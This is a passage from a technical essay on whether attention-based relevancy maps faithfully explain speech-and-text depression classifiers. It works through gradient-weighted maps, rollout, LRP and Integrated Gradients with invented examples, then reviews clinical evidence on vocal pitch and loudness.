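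In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter object mainly that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. A working network computes its weights from the input, and the trained network would not have produced the weights that highlight "was" for that review. A fairer test is to train a whole network to produce different weights while making the same predictions.

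The results of this fairer test were mixed. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the alternative weights performed less reliably than the ones the networks had learned, which suggests that the learned weights contain something useful. But *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the adversarial training did find alternative weights, so attention is not always a faithful explanation. According to *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021), Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the dataset, the model and the definition of explanation. Attention can help if a plausible explanation is enough.

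The two sides were to some extent testing different claims. Replacing the weights of a finished network shows how much a particular prediction depends on where the weight falls, but it is a poor way to find out what else the network might have learned. A nurse who wants to know whether "not sleeping" produced the label needs the first kind of information. If the weight could move to "evenings" without affecting the label, she shouldn't take the bright colour on "sleeping" as the reason for it.

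### Raw attention since then

The 2019 numbers don't apply directly to speech transformers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes that the debate mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers with one attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. But there is little reason to expect raw weights to be a better guide in transformers, since each additional layer further mixes information from different positions.

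Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied the favourable case, where attention weights correlate well with other measures of importance. They tested in experiments whether attention maps increased people's trust and reliance, and concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. This is evidence about whether the maps are useful more than whether they are faithful, and a faithful map should sometimes lower trust, for example when it highlights the refrigerator's hum.

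*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It examines what happens when a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the conditions where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but an averaged map shown to a clinician has the same limitation. The paper describes attention as a "routing" signal and cautions against reading it as a direct indicator of what information a model uses.

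Research on detecting depression has taken up this dispute unevenly. Ibrahimov and colleagues' survey calls the value of attention as an explanation debatable. It warns that weights can be unstable and may not reflect causal influence, and recommends combining attention with other methods. *AttentionDep*, which has the same first three authors, also acknowledges that there is little consensus, but then cites Wiegreffe and Pinter as having empirically validated the link between attention weights and importance. This overstates their result. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that Jain and Wallace's tests didn't rule out attention as an explanation, which is much weaker than showing that it is one.

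Ibrahimov and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. The derivative of the output with respect to a feature contains that feature's attention weight as a factor, so a larger weight should mean a larger influence. This is correct when the other factors are equal, but they seldom are, and they determine whether the influence is large or small and whether it counts for or against depression.

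### What gradients repair

In the one-layer classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight is v, so multiplying the weight by its gradient gives αv, the exact amount that position adds to the score. In the example, the product distinguishes the mention of the flat, which contributes nothing, from the mention of the sister, which counts against depression. The product is also small for an attention sink whose content has little effect. The Edinburgh method multiplies by the gradient before averaging the heads, so a head that hardly affects the label contributes little to the map.

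Serrano and Smith's removal tests support this fix, since gradients usually did better than raw weights. They tested only text and only the final attention layer, so their results are encouraging for the Edinburgh maps but don't show that the maps are faithful.

Multiplying by the gradient doesn't undo the mixing. The product αv measures what a position contributes, and that position may contain information from anywhere in the recording. If mixing has made v nearly the same everywhere, the gradients are nearly the same too, so the gradient-weighted map looks just like the raw one and the case of "waste" and "was" applies fully to it. Deng and colleagues try to trace relevance back to the positions it came from by accumulating the maps over the layers.

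## How gradient-weighted attention maps are computed

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, developed the calculation behind the Edinburgh maps to explain transformers that combine images with text. Deng and colleagues applied it to speech. The method traces information only through attention layers and can't trace how a recurrent network mixes it, so the Edinburgh group used transformers at every stage of their 2023 model.

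When the model makes a prediction, the program keeps every attention weight. It then works backwards from the depression score to find the gradient for each weight. The remaining steps are multiplication and addition, so computing a map takes little more computation than making a prediction.

### One layer

In each head, the attention weights form a square table, A. Each row holds the weights that one position gives to all the positions, including itself. The matching gradients of the depression score form a second table of the same size, ∇A. The gradient-weighted map for the layer is

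Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries and ⁺ means replacing negative products with zero.

If a speaker says only two sentences, s1, "My sister rings me most evenings", and s2, "I'm not sleeping", the speech-level stage has three positions. The table below follows the [CLS] row through a layer with two heads, using invented numbers.

| [CLS] row | [CLS] | s1 | s2 |
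|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, weights | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradients | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Head 1, products | 0.02 | −0.35 | 0.04 |
| Head 2, weights | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Head 2, gradients | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Head 2, products | 0 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Mean of the raw weights | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean of the products, signs kept | 0.01 | −0.115 | 0.22 |
| Gradient-weighted map | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

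A map of the raw weights would rank the sentence about the sister above the one about sleeplessness, 0.45 to 0.30, because head 1 gives the sister sentence most of its attention. The gradient-weighted map reverses the order, with 0.22 for sleeplessness and 0.06 for the sister.

Chefer and colleagues use the gradients partly to decide how much weight to give each attention head. They cite *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which scores whole heads but doesn't trace relevance back to the input, so it doesn't produce a map of words.

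### Accumulating over the layers

To keep track of how the layers mix information, the program builds a relevancy map, R, with one row and one column per position. R starts as the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each position initially contains only itself. The program then goes through the layers from the input upwards and updates the map at each one:

R ← R + ĀR

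The product ĀR traces information back to its source. If [CLS] draws on s2, and s2 has already drawn on s1, s1 gets some of the relevance. Adding the old R accounts for the network's skip connections, which carry each representation past the attention layer unchanged. When Chefer and colleagues kept only the product at each step and used the resulting maps to outline objects in photographs, average precision fell from 13.1 to 0.1.

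Let the [CLS] row from the table above belong to the first of two layers, and let the other two rows take some simple values. After the first layer, R is:

| Row | [CLS] | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| s1 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

The 0.40 means that the representation of "I'm not sleeping" now contains information from the sentence about the sister. In the second layer, let the [CLS] row of Ā be (0.10, 0.05, 0.30). The update adds the following to the two sentences' scores:

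- s1: 0.10 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 1.10 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.181
- s2: 0.10 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.30 × 1.10 = 0.352

The final [CLS] row is (1.111, 0.241, 0.572). The program ignores the first number, which belongs to [CLS] itself, and uses the other two as the sentences' relevancy scores. The sentence about sleeplessness still ranks first, but its score is now a little over twice that of the sentence about the sister, down from nearly four times. About half of the sister sentence's score, 0.12, came through s2.

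So the method partly accounts for mixing, which gradient weighting alone did not. But it gives s1 credit for the information that passed through s2 without reducing the credit given to s2, whose diagonal entry never drops below one.

Unlike the products in the previous section's one-layer classifier, the scores also aren't shares of the depression score. A gradient in the first layer already includes what the second layer does with the information. The update multiplies by the second layer's gradients again, so relevance that passed through both layers has been multiplied by two gradients.

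The relevance ranking can therefore change even when the model's decisions stay the same. Multiplying both of the model's final scores, "depressed" and "normal", by ten would leave every recording's label unchanged but make every gradient ten times larger. Relevance that came through one layer would grow tenfold, and relevance that came through two would grow a hundredfold. In the example, s1 would end at 14.2 and s2 at 10.4, so the sister would now rank first.

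Real maps are probably less sensitive than this. Chefer and colleagues note that the gradients typically make the accumulated values small, and products of small numbers are smaller still. The ranking then depends mostly on relevance that came through a single layer. This makes the ranking more stable, but the map does less to trace mixed information back to its source.

### Adding the sound

Once the program has ranked the sentences, it repeats the calculation within the most relevant ones to score their words and patches of sound. The 2023 model needs three relevancy maps for this. Rᵗᵗ tracks how text positions influence one another, Rᵃᵃ does the same for patches of sound, and Rᵗᵃ tracks how each patch influences each text position. The first two start as identity matrices. Rᵗᵃ starts at zero because the text positions contain no information from the audio until the first cross-attention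 layer.

Self-attention layers update the text map and the sound map by the rule above. The self-attention layers in the text part also update Rᵗᵃ by the rule Rᵗᵃ ← Rᵗᵃ + ĀRᵗᵃ. If "started" already contains information from the pause before it, and the [CLS] token then attends to "started", the pause becomes relevant to [CLS] as well.

Before each cross-attention layer, the program normalises the sound map. It subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row by its sum so that the row adds up to one, and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues do this to give equal importance to a position's original content and what it has taken from its surroundings. Without this step, the small gradients would leave the second part close to zero. However, normalising also removes information about how strongly each patch mixed with its surroundings. A patch whose row holds 0.001 and 0.003 ends up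 with 0.25 and 0.75, and so does one with 0.1 and 0.3, although the second drew on its surroundings a hundred times as much.

The cross-attention update is where the two groups differ. Written in the same notation, with a bar for a normalised map, the formulas are:

- Deng and colleagues: Rᵗᵃ ← Rᵗᵃ + Ā R̄ᵃᵃ
- Chefer and colleagues: Rᵗᵃ ← Rᵗᵃ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā R̄ᵃᵃ

Both methods use the sound map to pass each patch's relevance to the patches it drew information from. Chefer and colleagues also multiply by the text map with its rows and columns swapped. This extra factor gives the [CLS] token credit for sounds that other words attended to, in proportion to how much information those words drew from [CLS].

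The Edinburgh formula and the original can rank the same patches differently. Suppose that ĀR̄ᵃᵃ gives the [CLS] token 0.02 for a patch in the pause and 0.10 for a patch of voice, and gives "started" 0.30 and 0.05 for the same two patches. The Edinburgh formula adds 0.02 and 0.10 to the [CLS] row, so the voice looks five times as relevant as the pause. If the normalised text map has 1.2 for [CLS] on itself and 0.5 for "started" on [CLS], the original formula adds 1.2 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.174 for the pause and 1.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.145 for the voice, so the pause looks more relevant.

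Deng and colleagues don't comment on the difference, which could be a deliberate simplification or a slip in the printed formula. I would not call it an error, because their version is reasonable.

Only the [CLS] token passes to the speech-level stage, so the sound that reaches this token is what matters. The shorter formula counts the sound that [CLS] picks up directly, and the next self-attention layer can still add what "started" has picked up. The extra factor seems to measure instead how much the content of [CLS] affected what the other words picked up from the sound.

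The available evidence doesn't settle this question. When Chefer and colleagues removed the text-side and sound-side factors together, average precision on the object-outlining task fell from 13.1 to 11.5. They didn't remove the text-side factor alone, and outlines of objects in photographs are very different from pauses in speech. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a review by Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) of explanations for models with several kinds of input, concludes that attention-based methods are the most widely used but often miss part of the interaction between inputs, and that cross-attention remains hard to interpret.

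After the last layer, the program reads the [CLS] row of Rᵗᵗ for the words and the [CLS] row of Rᵗᵃ for the patches. The 2025 sound-only model needs only the basic update.

### The missing evidence against depression

In the two-sentence example, the sentence about the sister's calls scored −0.35 in head 1, which is evidence against depression, and 0.12 in head 2, which is weaker evidence for it. The signed mean is −0.115, so on balance the sentence counted against depression in that layer. But the map gives it 0.06, which a clinician would read as mild evidence for depression.

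The rule responsible comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, where Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) keep only the positive products because these resemble positive relevance. Their 2021 method uses the same rule. In the 2020 paper, they criticise another method, attention rollout, for adding up contributions that should have cancelled out. But their own rule removes the negative products before averaging the heads, so a negative contribution from one head can't cancel a positive one from another. If the program averaged first and then removed negatives, s1 would get zero in this layer. The map would still omit the evidence against depression, but it would no longer show that evidence as supporting depression.

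One possible remedy is to keep the signs throughout, which Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) tested on an image classifier in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. In pictures with two kinds of animal, the signed map gave positive scores to the animal they asked about and negative scores to the other, with less background noise than the positive-only map. It did badly on pictures of a single object. They attribute this to all of the classifier's 1,000 classes depending on the same part of such a picture, so that the gradient reflects a mixture of the 999 other classes and can even favour the background. When they ignored the signs altogether, the maps could no longer distinguish one class from another.

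Cui and colleagues support these conclusions mainly with example pictures. A depression classifier has only one alternative class, so their explanation for the failure doesn't directly apply, and signed maps might work better for speech. But signs create a problem when the program multiplies maps from different layers. Two negative entries, such as −0.3 and −0.4, multiply to +0.12, so evidence against depression is again counted as support.

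A second map, computed from the gradients of the "normal" score, can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the "normal" score always falls by as much as the "depressed" score rises. All the gradients in the example then change sign, and the layer's "normal" map gives 0.175 to the sister and nothing to the sleeplessness. Subtracting this 0.175 from the sister's 0.06 in the depression map gives the signed result, −0.115. This subtraction works for a single layer, but not after the maps have been accumulated over several layers.

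Deng and colleagues' sound-only method, first described in *A Frame-based Attention Interpretation Method for Relevant Acoustic Feature Extraction* (2024), uses the "normal" score for speakers whom the model correctly classified as normal. However, clinicians need that score most when they see a "depressed" label and want to know what evidence counted against it.

The depression map can also mislead when the evidence is positive, because it reflects only the "depressed" score, while the label depends on which of the two scores is higher. The map would highlight a sentence that raises the "depressed" score by 0.3 and the "normal" score by 0.5, even though that sentence makes a "depressed" label less likely. Computing the gradients of the difference between the scores would avoid this.

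### What the gradients and the attention weights leave out

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can mislead, using a function whose output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero, and any score multiplied by the gradient is also zero.

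Something similar could happen when a speaker mentions hopelessness, sleeplessness and loss of interest in the same minute. If part of the network is already at its maximum output, slightly reducing attention to any one of them would hardly change the depression score, so all three would get small gradients. Speech with the strongest signs of depression could then produce the smallest relevancy scores, before any rescaling.

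Attention weights also cover only part of what a transformer computes. They determine how much information one position receives from another, while separate numbers, called value vectors, determine what that information is. Feed-forward layers then transform each position separately. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues called reducing an attention head to its weights "myopic". Their earlier method followed relevance through every layer of the network, but the 2021 method does not.

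The gradients partly compensate for this omission, because they depend on the value vectors and on all later computation in the network. If the network ignores what a position contributes, the gradient for that contribution is zero. The accumulation step can still cause errors. For example, a feed-forward layer might erase most of the information from "sleeping" in the representation of "started", but the relevancy map would keep the entry that links them. If later layers then make heavy use of "started", the map will overstate the relevance of "sleeping".

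### Why brightness isn't comparable

The sentence scores and the word scores come from separate calculations. The program ranks the sentences with the speech-level map, then computes new relevancy maps within each of the top sentences. It doesn't multiply a word's score by the score of its sentence. A word in the second most relevant sentence may therefore matter more or less than an equally bright word in the most relevant one. The program doesn't compute word maps for lower-ranked sentences.

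Relevance scores for words and sounds aren't on a common scale either. Text relevance starts from the identity matrix and builds up over all the text layers, whereas sound relevance starts from zero and passes through the normalised sound map. A clinician might want to know early on whether the model relied more on how the man spoke than on what he said, but wouldn't be able to conclude this from seeing that the patches around "started" look brighter than the word itself.

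The final step is to turn scores into colours. In the 2023 maps, brighter words have higher scores, and patches become more transparent as their scores fall. For the sound-only model, Deng and colleagues take the five most relevant sentences and rescale the scores within each one:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The method rescales the scores within each sentence so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which is called min–max scaling. It then treats stretches of sound that score above 0.3 as relevant. Scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 become 0, 0.5 and 1, as do scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so a sentence that hardly affected the prediction can look exactly like one that decided it. Every recording also has five top sentences, even if none of them mattered much.

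One extreme value can have the opposite effect. Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 2 become 0, 1, 1 and 1, so three of the four stretches count as relevant. If a fifth stretch scores 11, perhaps because a door slammed, those three fall to 0.1, well below the threshold, and only the fifth stretch remains on the map. Printing the unscaled range beside each map would let a clinician notice both problems, but someone would first have to establish what range is normal for the model.

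### Other ways to compute a map

The simplest method related to the gradient-weighted map is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It averages the attention heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to account for skip connections, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. In the first layer of the two-sentence example, the [CLS] row becomes (0.625, 0.225, 0.15), which again ranks the sentence about the sister above the other one.

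Rollout helps with mixing. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out the input words one at a time to measure each word's effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage was much smaller for a language model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

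Attention rollout uses no gradients, so it produces the same map whether the class being explained is "depressed" or "normal". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation, although it treats rollout as closely reflecting how the network routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) adds that the "propagation" in a rollout map is a property of the calculation rather than an exact account of how the network's representations change. The same caution applies to the gradient-weighted version, which is essentially rollout with better weights.

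Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and divides it among the positions and numbers of each layer, working back layer by layer to the input. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the contributions in every layer should add up to the score. In the one-layer classifier of the previous section, the three sentences contributed 1.5, 0 and −0.2 to a score of 1.3, and LRP would assign them those amounts, including the negative one.

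LRP is harder to apply to transformers. A skip connection might add 1,000 and −999 to get 1, and LRP would then assign relevances of 1,000 and −999, which sum to the correct total but are far larger than the other relevances. Attention also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and Chefer and colleagues proved that the basic LRP rule doesn't preserve total relevance in that case. Their 2020 method added normalisation to fix both problems. In 2021 they dropped LRP because it needs custom code for every layer, and removing it barely changed their results when they masked parts of the input.

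Newer versions of LRP handle attention directly. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains that early adaptations to transformers didn't pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Achtibat and colleagues published an attention-aware version in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of it, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient, with special rules for the attention, normalisation and nonlinear layers. This form takes a single backward pass, which considerably reduces the computation that deterred Chefer and colleagues.

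Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, addresses the problem of flat regions. It compares the input x with a neutral baseline x′, and averages the gradient over the straight line between them instead of using only the end point:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

For the function that stops rising at 1, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. Applying the method to words and sound together would put both on one scale and keep the evidence against depression.

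| Method | What it uses | Differs between "depressed" and "normal"? | Shows evidence against? | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | No | No | 1 |
| Gradient-weighted map | Attention weights and their gradients | Yes | No | Nothing fixed |
| LRP | Computations in every layer | In principle, but barely in Chefer and colleagues' image tests | Yes, unless the version keeps only positive values | The class score |
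| Integrated Gradients | Input gradients between a baseline and the input | Yes | Yes | The change in score from the baseline |

Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each map, which is manageable for one patient. Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input with a score near zero, such as a black image. The obvious equivalent for speech is silence, but a silent recording may not score near zero, because long pauses are a reported sign of depression. If the model gives silence a high depression score, the man's two-second pause could get almost no attribution, because it hardly differs from the baseline.

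Even well-founded methods can divide credit among inputs differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, which start at 0 and rise to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it determines the output throughout. Shapley–Shubik, a cost-sharing method from economics, gives each input half, because the output would have stayed at 0 if either input had. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The same problem would arise with a depression model that responds only when a speaker mentions both low mood and poor sleep.

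## What a clinician can read from highlighted sentences, words and sound

A clinician who opens an attention map sees a ranking of sentences, then coloured words within the top ones, then a spectrogram with some regions highlighted. Only experiments can show whether the highlights reflect what the model used. Even if they do, the clinician still has to work out what the highlighted material is and whether it is evidence of depression. This is much harder for sound than for words, which the clinician can mostly judge by listening to the recording.

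### The one published example

Deng and colleagues illustrate their 2023 method with a randomly drawn true positive, printing its two most relevant and two least relevant sentences. The two most relevant refer to depression directly, for instance "depression has been kicking in". In these sentences, the attention map highlights the words "depression", "taking", "over", "I", "myself" and "bad".

The example was drawn at random, which is better than picking one by hand, and the map looks sensible. But the recording is a very easy case. The speaker says they are depressed, and a nurse who heard that would ask about it without help from a program. The map would be more useful for a patient who talks only about being tired, and the paper includes no such case.

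Some of the highlighted words are also more informative than others. "Depression" is clear on its own. "Taking" and "over" presumably belong together, and they are worrying only if an illness is taking over. "Bad" could come from "I feel bad" or from "not bad".

Depressed people use first-person singular pronouns, such as "I" and "myself", more often when they speak, according to *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*. But nearly everyone who talks about their life says "I", so a highlighted "I" on the attention map is not enough to go on. A clinician would also have to count the pronouns in the whole recording and know what count is normal.

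### Checking the words against the recording

A nurse can check several things by playing a highlighted sentence and a little of what surrounds it:

- The transcript may be wrong. If Whisper transcribes "I'm not sleeping" as "I'm now sleeping", the map will colour a word that nobody said.
- The words may belong to someone else in the room. In a clinic, the nurse's own question ("Have you felt hopeless?") could enter the transcript as if the patient had said it. Deng and colleagues describe no step for separating speakers, and they hardly needed one, because D-Vlog's videos show one person talking to a camera.
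- The sentence may contain a negation. "Depression" can be just as bright in "I don't think it's depression".
- The speaker may be quoting a friend, a film or a song.
- The speaker may be describing another person, or a depression that ended years ago.

The nurse can do all of this without knowing how transformers work. If the sentence passes every check, she knows that the patient said these words about their own present state, and she can ask them about it.

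The clinician should also listen to the part of the conversation after the map ends. The model receives at most 42 sentences, which is only about a third of a ten-minute conversation. A patient might say "I was in a terrible state" in the second minute and "that was before the tablets, and I've been fine since" in the sixth. The map would highlight the first remark and omit the second. Unless the display marked the cutoff, she could not tell from the map whether the model had never received a later sentence or had received it and given it little weight.

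### A relative's depression

Take an invented false positive. A woman who isn't depressed tells the nurse:

> My brother's depression came back after Christmas. He rings at night and says, "I can't do this any more." I drive over and sit with him, so I'm pretty tired myself.

The program returns "depressed". The map ranks her second sentence highest and the first one next, and it highlights "depression", "I", "can't" and "more".

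The attention map for this case looks much like the one for the published true positive, which also highlights "depression" and "I". After listening to the recording for about ten seconds, a clinician can tell that the speaker is talking about her brother's depression and quoting him when she says "I". Zhu and colleagues' language-model system sometimes made the same kind of error.

The map was useful here because it showed the nurse two sentences she could check, and they turned out to be poor grounds for the label. In a longer recording, the highlighting could save her several minutes of listening.

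But the nurse can't conclude that the woman is well. People who look after a depressed relative can become depressed too, and the third sentence, which ranks low on the map, is about the woman's own tiredness. Although the nurse has found a fault in the evidence, she still needs to ask the woman how she is.

The map also doesn't show how the model related the words to one another. The program computes a table of relevance between words, but Deng and colleagues display only the row for the [CLS] token. The row for "depression" might show that the model used "brother's" when it updated that word. Displaying this row would improve the map with little extra work, but the nurse still couldn't tell whether the model discounted the depression because of "brother's" or treated the word as another sad detail.

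### Where, not which property

When the word "sleeping" is highlighted in a transcript, a clinician can see both where the highlight is and what it marks. A highlight on a spectrogram marks a time and frequency, but the sound there has many properties, and the highlight doesn't show which of them it refers to.

When the man in the earlier recording says "started", his vocal folds might open and close 120 times a second. This produces energy at 120 hertz (cycles per second) and at multiples of it, such as 240, 360 and 480. These are the harmonics, and they appear on the spectrogram as a stack of bright bands. Many things can change them:

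| Change | Effect on the bands |
|---|---|
| Lower pitch | They move down and closer together |
| Quieter voice | They get dimmer |
| Breathier voice | The upper ones fade into noise |
| Different vowel | Different bands become the strongest |
| Microphone further away | They get dimmer, and echoes from the room may blur them |

In the 2023 example, the highlighted regions correspond to high-intensity harmonics, so the model drew on the stronger parts of the speaker's voiced speech. A clinician can't tell from this whether pitch, loudness, breathiness, the vowel or the microphone mattered. Any of them could produce a highlight in the same place, and they have very different medical meanings.

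Deng and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which acoustic features the highlighted regions contain and whether these are related to depression. They also suspect that the cross-attention module, which links sound to words, steered the map towards articulated speech. If so, the highlighted sound may partly repeat the highlighted words, and a nurse who sees both the word "depression" and a stretch of voice highlighted shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

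Pauses are similarly hard to interpret. A standard AST patch is about 0.16 seconds wide, so the man's two-second pause would span about a dozen patches. If one of them were bright, the nurse would know that the model used something in the silence, but not what. It could have been the length of the pause or the refrigerator's hum, which is easiest to pick up when nobody is talking.

### From highlighted strips to loudness and pitch

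The group's 2025 method attempts to fill this gap by measuring the highlighted sound. It takes the strips of spectrogram that pass the relevance threshold in the top five sentences. The program openSMILE then measures a standard set of acoustic features at the matching moments of the original recording. Researchers designed these features to capture emotional changes in the voice. The output is a list of named quantities, such as loudness and fundamental frequency (F0), the rate of vocal fold vibration, which listeners hear as pitch.

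Deng and colleagues compared these measurements between the model's 60 true positives and 41 true negatives. They adjusted for sex, which strongly affects pitch, and applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Their significance threshold of 0.002 suggests that they tested 25 features (0.05 divided by 25). The highlighted speech of the depressed speakers was quieter and lower in pitch (F0). Their "preliminary interpretation" is that the model identifies these reductions as signals of depression.

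This improves on bright harmonics because a nurse can listen for a quiet voice. But openSMILE measures the sound at the moments the map selected, and the model may have responded to some other property of that sound. The strips in this version cover all frequencies, so the map identifies only moments. If the model labelled the man "depressed" because of the refrigerator's hum, the map would select the moments when the hum was useful to the model, and openSMILE would report the loudness and pitch of his speech at those moments.

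The selection also makes some features hard to measure. Each strip lasts about 20 milliseconds, which is about 2.4 cycles of a voice at 120 hertz. Jitter and shimmer, which measure how much the timing and strength of the voice vary from one cycle to the next, need a longer stretch of sound, and pause length can only be measured from the whole pause. Neighbouring strips that all pass the threshold would provide a longer stretch, but openSMILE could still receive a slow sentence as separate fragments.

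### Other explanations for the quieter speech

Even if loudness is the right property to look at, the comparison doesn't establish that the map's highlighting reflects it, because Deng and colleagues report measurements for highlighted speech without comparing them with the rest of each recording. The invented loudness levels below show why this matters.

| Case | Speaker | Highlighted speech | Other speech |
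|---|---|---|---|
| A | Depressed | 60 dB | 60 dB |
| A | Normal | 65 dB | 65 dB |
| B | Depressed | 60 dB | 65 dB |
| B | Normal | 65 dB | 65 dB |

Both cases give the same published result, a difference of 5 decibels in highlighted speech. In case B, the map selects the depressed speaker's quiet moments. In case A, that speaker is quiet throughout, so randomly chosen strips would have shown the same difference. The researchers had the full recordings and could have filled in the last column with little extra work.

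The two groups' maps also explain different scores, because one shows what raised the "depressed" score and the other what raised the "normal" score. If two people, one from each group, both speak at 60 to 65 decibels, and the model treats quiet speech as a sign of depression and loud speech as a sign of health, the maps would select one person's quiet moments and the other's loud moments. openSMILE would then measure a difference in loudness between two equally loud speakers. This difference would correctly show how the model uses loudness, but it would not be evidence that depressed people speak more quietly. Computing the "depressed" map for everyone would remove this ambiguity.

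Leaving out the model's errors probably exaggerates the difference too. If the model does rely on loudness, it will tend to miss depressed people with loud voices and wrongly flag quiet people who are well. Including these speakers would narrow the difference.

Recorded loudness also depends on the microphone and its distance from the person talking. In open space, moving a phone from 25 to 50 centimetres away lowers the recorded level of a voice by about 6 decibels, which is more than the difference in the table. Video diarists use different microphones at different distances, and phones and editing software often adjust the volume automatically. Someone filming from bed and someone presenting a new coat to an audience might therefore differ in recorded loudness even if their moods were the same.

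Microphone distance can't explain the lower pitch, which makes that finding harder to dismiss. But people usually raise their pitch when they speak louder, so the lower loudness and lower pitch may be a single finding that people address the camera less energetically. Depression could cause that, but so could the kind of video they are making.

### Clinical evidence on pitch and loudness

Deng and colleagues note that both reductions agree with documented clinical findings. For average pitch, that support is now rather thin.

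*The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment* (Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that pitch was 1.82 hertz lower in people with depression, with a p-value of 0.56. The test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 8 hertz lower to 4 hertz higher. For a voice at 200 hertz, even a drop of 8 hertz is less than one semitone, the smallest step on a piano.

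The pooled studies vary in population and quality, so this isn't strong evidence that pitch stays the same either. One used people with rheumatoid arthritis as its cases and compared them with healthy volunteers. Another reported lower pitch in women with depressive symptoms (182 against 192 hertz) but higher pitch in men (152 against 125). A third reported a pitch of 76 to 80 hertz for women, but women in the other studies average 182 to 225, so its figures are probably in another unit. Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues rated only one of the 17 studies in their wider review as methodologically strong.

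Pitch can be measured in many ways besides its average. *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* tested 30 measures of pitch and its changes in Chinese women, and 16 of them were linked to depression in a second group as well. Researchers often study how much pitch varies, since depressed speech often sounds flat, but the results conflict. In *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization*, pitch varied less in people with depression when they talked about fear, with a fairly large effect size of −0.89. Yet *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, which followed patients through sleep deprivation therapy, linked lower variability to better moods.

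The case for loudness is stronger, at least in some studies. *Acoustic differences between healthy and depressed people* compared the two groups in four tasks with positive content: answering questions, reading aloud, describing pictures, and a video-based task. In every task, the depressed group's average loudness was less than half that of the healthy group. The effect sizes (partial eta squared) ranged from 0.20 to 0.26, and the researchers count anything above 0.14 as large. The reading result is especially helpful because word choice presumably can't explain it.

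Other work on loudness is less clear. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* mentions conflicting results, and Cantor-Cutiva and colleagues couldn't pool the loudness studies because too few reported usable numbers. Uy and colleagues count 38 studies that measured loudness and describe speech in depression as "generally quieter". But only 2 of the 68 studies in their review tested their findings or models on an independent dataset.

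*Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, a comparison of two German clinics, analysed 64 patients and 71 healthy people, who told a positive and a negative story from their lives. The researchers extracted more than 80 features. Average pitch and average loudness did not differ significantly between patients and healthy people.

In the negative stories, shimmer was higher in patients than in healthy people at the Aachen clinic (14.7 against 12.7) but lower at the Oldenburg clinic (14.7 against 16.9). The two healthy groups differed from each other by about twice as much as patients and healthy people did in Aachen. Oldenburg's participants were older, but the analysis adjusted for age, and the researchers attributed the reversal to recording conditions. Those conditions vary far more across YouTube recordings than between the two clinics, which both used a tablet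 on a desk in a quiet room, although the tablets were different makes and the distance to the speaker wasn't fixed.

### Pauses and speech rate

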